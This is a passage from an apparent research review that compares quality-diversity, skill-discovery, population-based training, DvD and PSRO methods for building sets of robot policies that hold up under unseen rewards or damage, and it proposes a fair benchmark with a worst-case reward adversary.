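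### An early test against learned skills

*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige et al., 2022) compared four QD methods with four methods that reward distinguishable skills. The QD methods were MAP-Elites, PGA-MAP-Elites, and a version of each that learns its own descriptors (AURORA and PGA-AURORA). The skill methods combined a task reward with the diversity reward from either DIAYN or DADS, a relative of DIAYN that rewards skills for having predictable and distinct effects. Two added the rewards together, and the other two, called SMERL, rewarded diversity only when the policy was close to optimal.

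Every method trained for two hours on the same type of graphics card, with five seeds. The archives had 1,024 cells. After training, the researchers changed the gravity, weakened one leg of a simulated robot, or moved the target in a maze. Without further training, they tried every learned policy 100 times in the new conditions and reported the one with the best median return.

When gravity or leg strength changed by less than half, the QD methods that use gradients performed about as well as the skill methods, and the QD methods without gradients did worse. At a quarter of normal gravity, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its return, while the skill methods lost at least 60%. A QD method came first in 10 of the 12 most extreme conditions.

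Only the moved-target test changed the reward, and it produced no clear winner. PGA-MAP-Elites and PGA-AURORA did as well as the two methods that simply added the rewards. This is a little disappointing for QD, because the descriptor was the robot's final position, which is almost exactly what the new reward depends on. But the researchers had also set up the skill methods to vary the robot's position, so both groups had the same advantage.

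The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about small sets. First, Chalumeau and colleagues gave the methods equal computing time, which favours QD because simulators can run thousands of its evaluations in parallel. They note that QD methods sometimes need a hundred times as many environment steps. Second, the selection step tries 1,024 policies 100 times each, which takes up to 102,400 episodes, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a policy that works. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that skill methods would also benefit from a larger pool.

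They also tested whether a higher-level controller could combine the policies to jump over hurdles. It could do so only with the sets from PGA-MAP-Elites and from DIAYN with an added task reward. The QD methods had a clearer advantage in ease of use. Over a range of reasonable settings, the typical total fitness across all filled cells was higher for MAP-Elites than for DADS with an added task reward on every task tested.

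### Newer tests on damage and changed dynamics

The QDAC experiments used ten seeds and compared QDAC with DOMiNO, SMERL and three evolutionary QD methods. The task reward stayed the same while the dynamics changed, and the results depended on what changed. A version of QDAC with a learned model jumped the highest hurdles. The basic version could still walk without control of one knee, although PPGA, an evolutionary method that also uses policy gradients, did better overall on motor failure. When gravity changed, the basic version failed to adapt, and PPGA and DOMiNO did slightly better than the version with a learned model.

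*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) reports a similarly mixed result for URSA, a QD method that learns on a real four-legged robot. In simulation, the researchers disabled individual joints and whole legs, then used Bayesian optimisation to find a good skill in a few trials. DOMiNiC, which keeps all its skills close to optimal for the task, did worse than URSA when an upper-leg joint was damaged but better when whole legs were disabled. On the real robot, URSA beat DayDreamer, which learns a single policy, in every case except the failure of the back-right leg, though this comparison used only two independent runs.

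Chalumeau and colleagues found that a wider range of behaviours helps most after severe damage, as one would expect. The URSA result suggests the opposite, perhaps because a skill needs a large margin of performance to still work after the loss of a leg. Damage changes the successor features of every policy, so these tests provide little evidence about regret when the dynamics stay fixed and the reward changes.

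### What populations select for

Population-based training (PBT) tunes one agent. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the method, in which several networks train in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Periodically, a weak network copies the weights and hyperparameters of a stronger one, randomly changes the hyperparameters, and continues training. *Isaac Lab* (2025) includes PBT in a robot simulator because some training runs stall while others progress quickly.

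Members of such a population differ mainly in their settings, and copying removes differences in their behaviour. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a version in which the chance of copying a member is proportional to the exponential of its fitness. If the depot's population consists of A, B and C and the fitness is the value of glass, half of all copies are of A. Over repeated rounds A replaces B and C, and the worst-case regret over the unit ball with A alone is 1.063.

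PBT takes about as long as a single training run, but only if the designer has enough machines to run all the members at once. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that PBT selects members greedily. A low learning rate often helps at first and hurts later, so PBT can perform worse than a good schedule chosen by hand.

A larger population can still help with tuning. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), doubling the population from 8 to 16 members raised the best test accuracy on a set of puzzles from 79.4% to 81.0%. Each figure is the highest single evaluation of any member, so part of the gain may come from the larger population having more chances at a lucky result.

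Diversity via determinants (DvD), by contrast, tries to keep the members different. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by its actions in a sample of states. They compute the similarity of every pair of policies, which is 1 for identical policies and falls towards 0 with distance, and arrange these numbers in a matrix M. The population then maximises

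sum of the members' returns + λ · det(M)

The determinant is zero whenever two members are identical, however far they are from the rest, but total distance can still be large. At the depot, the squared distances between successor features, summed over all pairs, come to 2.26 for two copies of A and one of B, but only 1.82 for A, B and C. Maximizing squared distance would therefore select the set with the duplicate and leave a regret of 0.245, while maximizing the determinant would exclude that set because its determinant is zero.

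Too much weight on diversity can ruin good behaviour, so DvD switches the weight, λ, between 0 and 0.5, favouring whichever value has recently led to higher returns. Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that if a finite problem has at least as many distinct optimal policies as the population has members, then for some λ every member finds a different optimal policy. This result doesn't help when the reward is unknown, because the policies are all optimal for the same reward.

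The DvD experiment with simulated cheetah and ant robots is closer to that problem. The environment rewarded running both forward and backward, and three members trained with DvD learned to do both, while training without the diversity term did not. The population had access to both rewards during training, so the experiment does not test whether the population is prepared for an unseen one. On a difficult humanoid task, diversity helped the population find one good policy. Five members trained with DvD reached a median best return of 6,091 over seven seeds, compared with 5,654 for five members trained without the diversity term.

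Researchers do not agree on which differences between policies should count as diversity. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) collects several definitions, based on actions, determinants, or which opponents a policy can beat, and finds no consistent definition in reinforcement learning.

### When the opponent chooses rewards

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for games between learning agents, are closest to the worst-reward loop. Each player starts with one policy. In every round, the algorithm does the following:

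1. Estimate the payoff of every combination of the players' policies by simulation.
2. From this table, compute a mixture of policies for each player.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures, and add it to that player's list.

The rule in step 2 determines the method. If the mixture contains only the opponent's latest policy, PSRO becomes iterated best response. If it weights all earlier policies equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play. If there are two players and the mixture is an equilibrium of the current table, PSRO becomes the double oracle method.

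When the opponent chooses rewards, its "policies" are weight vectors w, and the designer's payoff is w·ψ. If the opponent can use any reward in a convex set W at every step, not only those on its list, it never needs a mixture. Its equilibrium choice against the designer's current set of policies is the single worst reward w̄, and the designer's next policy is the best response to w̄, exactly as in the worst-reward loop.

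PSRO can need more training runs than the worst-reward loop when its opponent keeps a list of rewards. At the second depot, suppose the designer starts with A, the opponent starts with the reward (0.8, 0.6), and each adds a best response every round. The designer's training runs return A, B, B and C. A and B are repeated because the opponent's list does not yet contain the worst reward for the current set. The worst-reward loop searches the whole ball after each addition, so it needs only two runs to add B and C.

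Another difference is exploration. Lanctot and colleagues found that equilibrium responses were too narrow and could fail against opponents outside any equilibrium, so they give every policy on the list at least a small probability. The same idea could help keep the loop from stopping at one cautious policy. If the set contains only C, training on the worst reward produces C again. But if the robot trains on a weighted average of one third glass-only reward and two thirds worst reward, its best response is A. The worst-case value is already optimal, but adding A would lower the regret.

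A PSRO player draws a policy from its mixture without seeing the opponent's choice, whereas the user of a set learns w before choosing a policy. Adding a new reward to the payoff table takes almost no computation, because each entry is a dot product w·ψ. In a general game, every entry requires simulation, and with K policies for each of n players the table has Kⁿ entries.

### The methods side by side

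The guarantees in this table assume exact training and estimates.

| Method | Specified beforehand | Number of policies | Training cost | Guarantee | Non-linear rewards | Selection at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-reward loop | Features, W | Grows until no gain; can be one | One run per policy, plus a final check | Best worst-case value, if the origin stays outside the hull | Not covered | Highest w·ψ |
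| Coverage (OLS, GPI-LS) | Features, W | Every policy some reward needs; can be exponential | One run per corner weight | Zero regret | Not covered | Highest w·ψ, or GPI |
| Diversity rewards | Number of skills; often a task reward and a threshold | Chosen | One joint run or one run per policy | None on regret | Possible by trial | Trials, or w·ψ if estimated |
| QD archives | Descriptor, cells, training reward | Up to one per cell, often about 1,000 | Very many evaluations | Loss of at most Lh, if every cell has its best policy | Covered if they depend smoothly on the descriptor | Descriptor lookup or trials |
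| PBT | One reward, range of settings | Chosen; usually one kept | One run per member, in parallel | None on regret | Only the training reward | Highest fitness |
| DvD | Reward, similarity measure | Chosen | One run per member, trained jointly | Distinct optimal policies, if enough exist | Possible by trial | Trials |
| PSRO | The game and its players | One per player and round | One run per player and round, plus the payoff table | Equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games (double oracle) | Any payoff, if the opponent can choose it | Draw from the mixture |

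Researchers have directly compared the methods in only some neighbouring rows. Zahavy and colleagues compared the worst-reward loop with training on single features and on random rewards, and Alegre and colleagues compared the loop with a coverage method on mean return. The DeepMind group's follow-up compared the worst reward with explicit diversity rewards, but judged the results by eye. Chalumeau and colleagues compared QD methods with diversity rewards, as did the experiments with QDAC and URSA.

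None of these experiments compares the worst-reward loop or a coverage method with a QD archive, PBT, DvD or PSRO, so any ranking across those groups is an inference from what each method optimises. That inference is fairly safe for PBT, which does not select policies for other rewards, but much less safe for a large archive, which might contain good policies for many linear rewards even though it was not designed to.

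### A fair test

A direct comparison would give every method the same features, W and number of environment steps. That number should include the steps used to estimate ψ and tune hyperparameters, since some methods are much more sensitive to their settings than others. With 10 million steps and episodes of 1,000 steps, MAP-Elites gets 10,000 evaluations, fewer than ten for each of 1,024 cells. A budget of equal computing time would be much more favorable to MAP-Elites, so researchers should report results for both budgets.

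The sets must also have the same size. For each k from 1 to 20, the researchers could reduce each archive or population to k policies with the subset search that produces a regret curve, using only information from training. For a method that returns one network with an adjustable input, such as QDAC, they would have to choose k fixed values of that input. The baselines should include random rewards, because they take no effort to design and did reasonably well in the grid world.

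Held-out rewards drawn from W would give the mean regret, but even thousands of them can miss the worst case. The researchers therefore need an adversary for each finished set:

1. Collect the policies from all the methods, together with some trained separately on a much larger budget, in one reference pool.
2. For each policy in the pool, find the reward in W under which it beats the best member of the set by the largest margin. This is a small convex problem.
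3. Take the reward with the largest margin, train a new policy on it with the larger budget, and add that policy to the pool.
4. Repeat until the largest margin stops growing, and report it as the worst-case regret.

The result is a lower bound, because the adversary may have missed a better policy. All the sets should be tested against the final pool; otherwise, sets tested later would face a stronger adversary than those tested earlier.

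In the main test, the user knows w and runs the member with the highest w·ψ. A separate test can hide w and allow each method a fixed number of trial episodes, which would show how much harder it is to choose from a large archive. A study of leg damage, *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026), similarly gives its selection rules the same candidates and number of trials. It also measures the chosen controller in a separate interval, so a lucky trial cannot inflate the final score.

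Researchers should run each method from many different starting policies and report the full spread of results, because the worst-reward loop can end with one policy or several. At least one environment should be small enough to compute every corner of K, so that they can check whether their adversary finds the true worst reward before they rely on the adversary for a walking robot.
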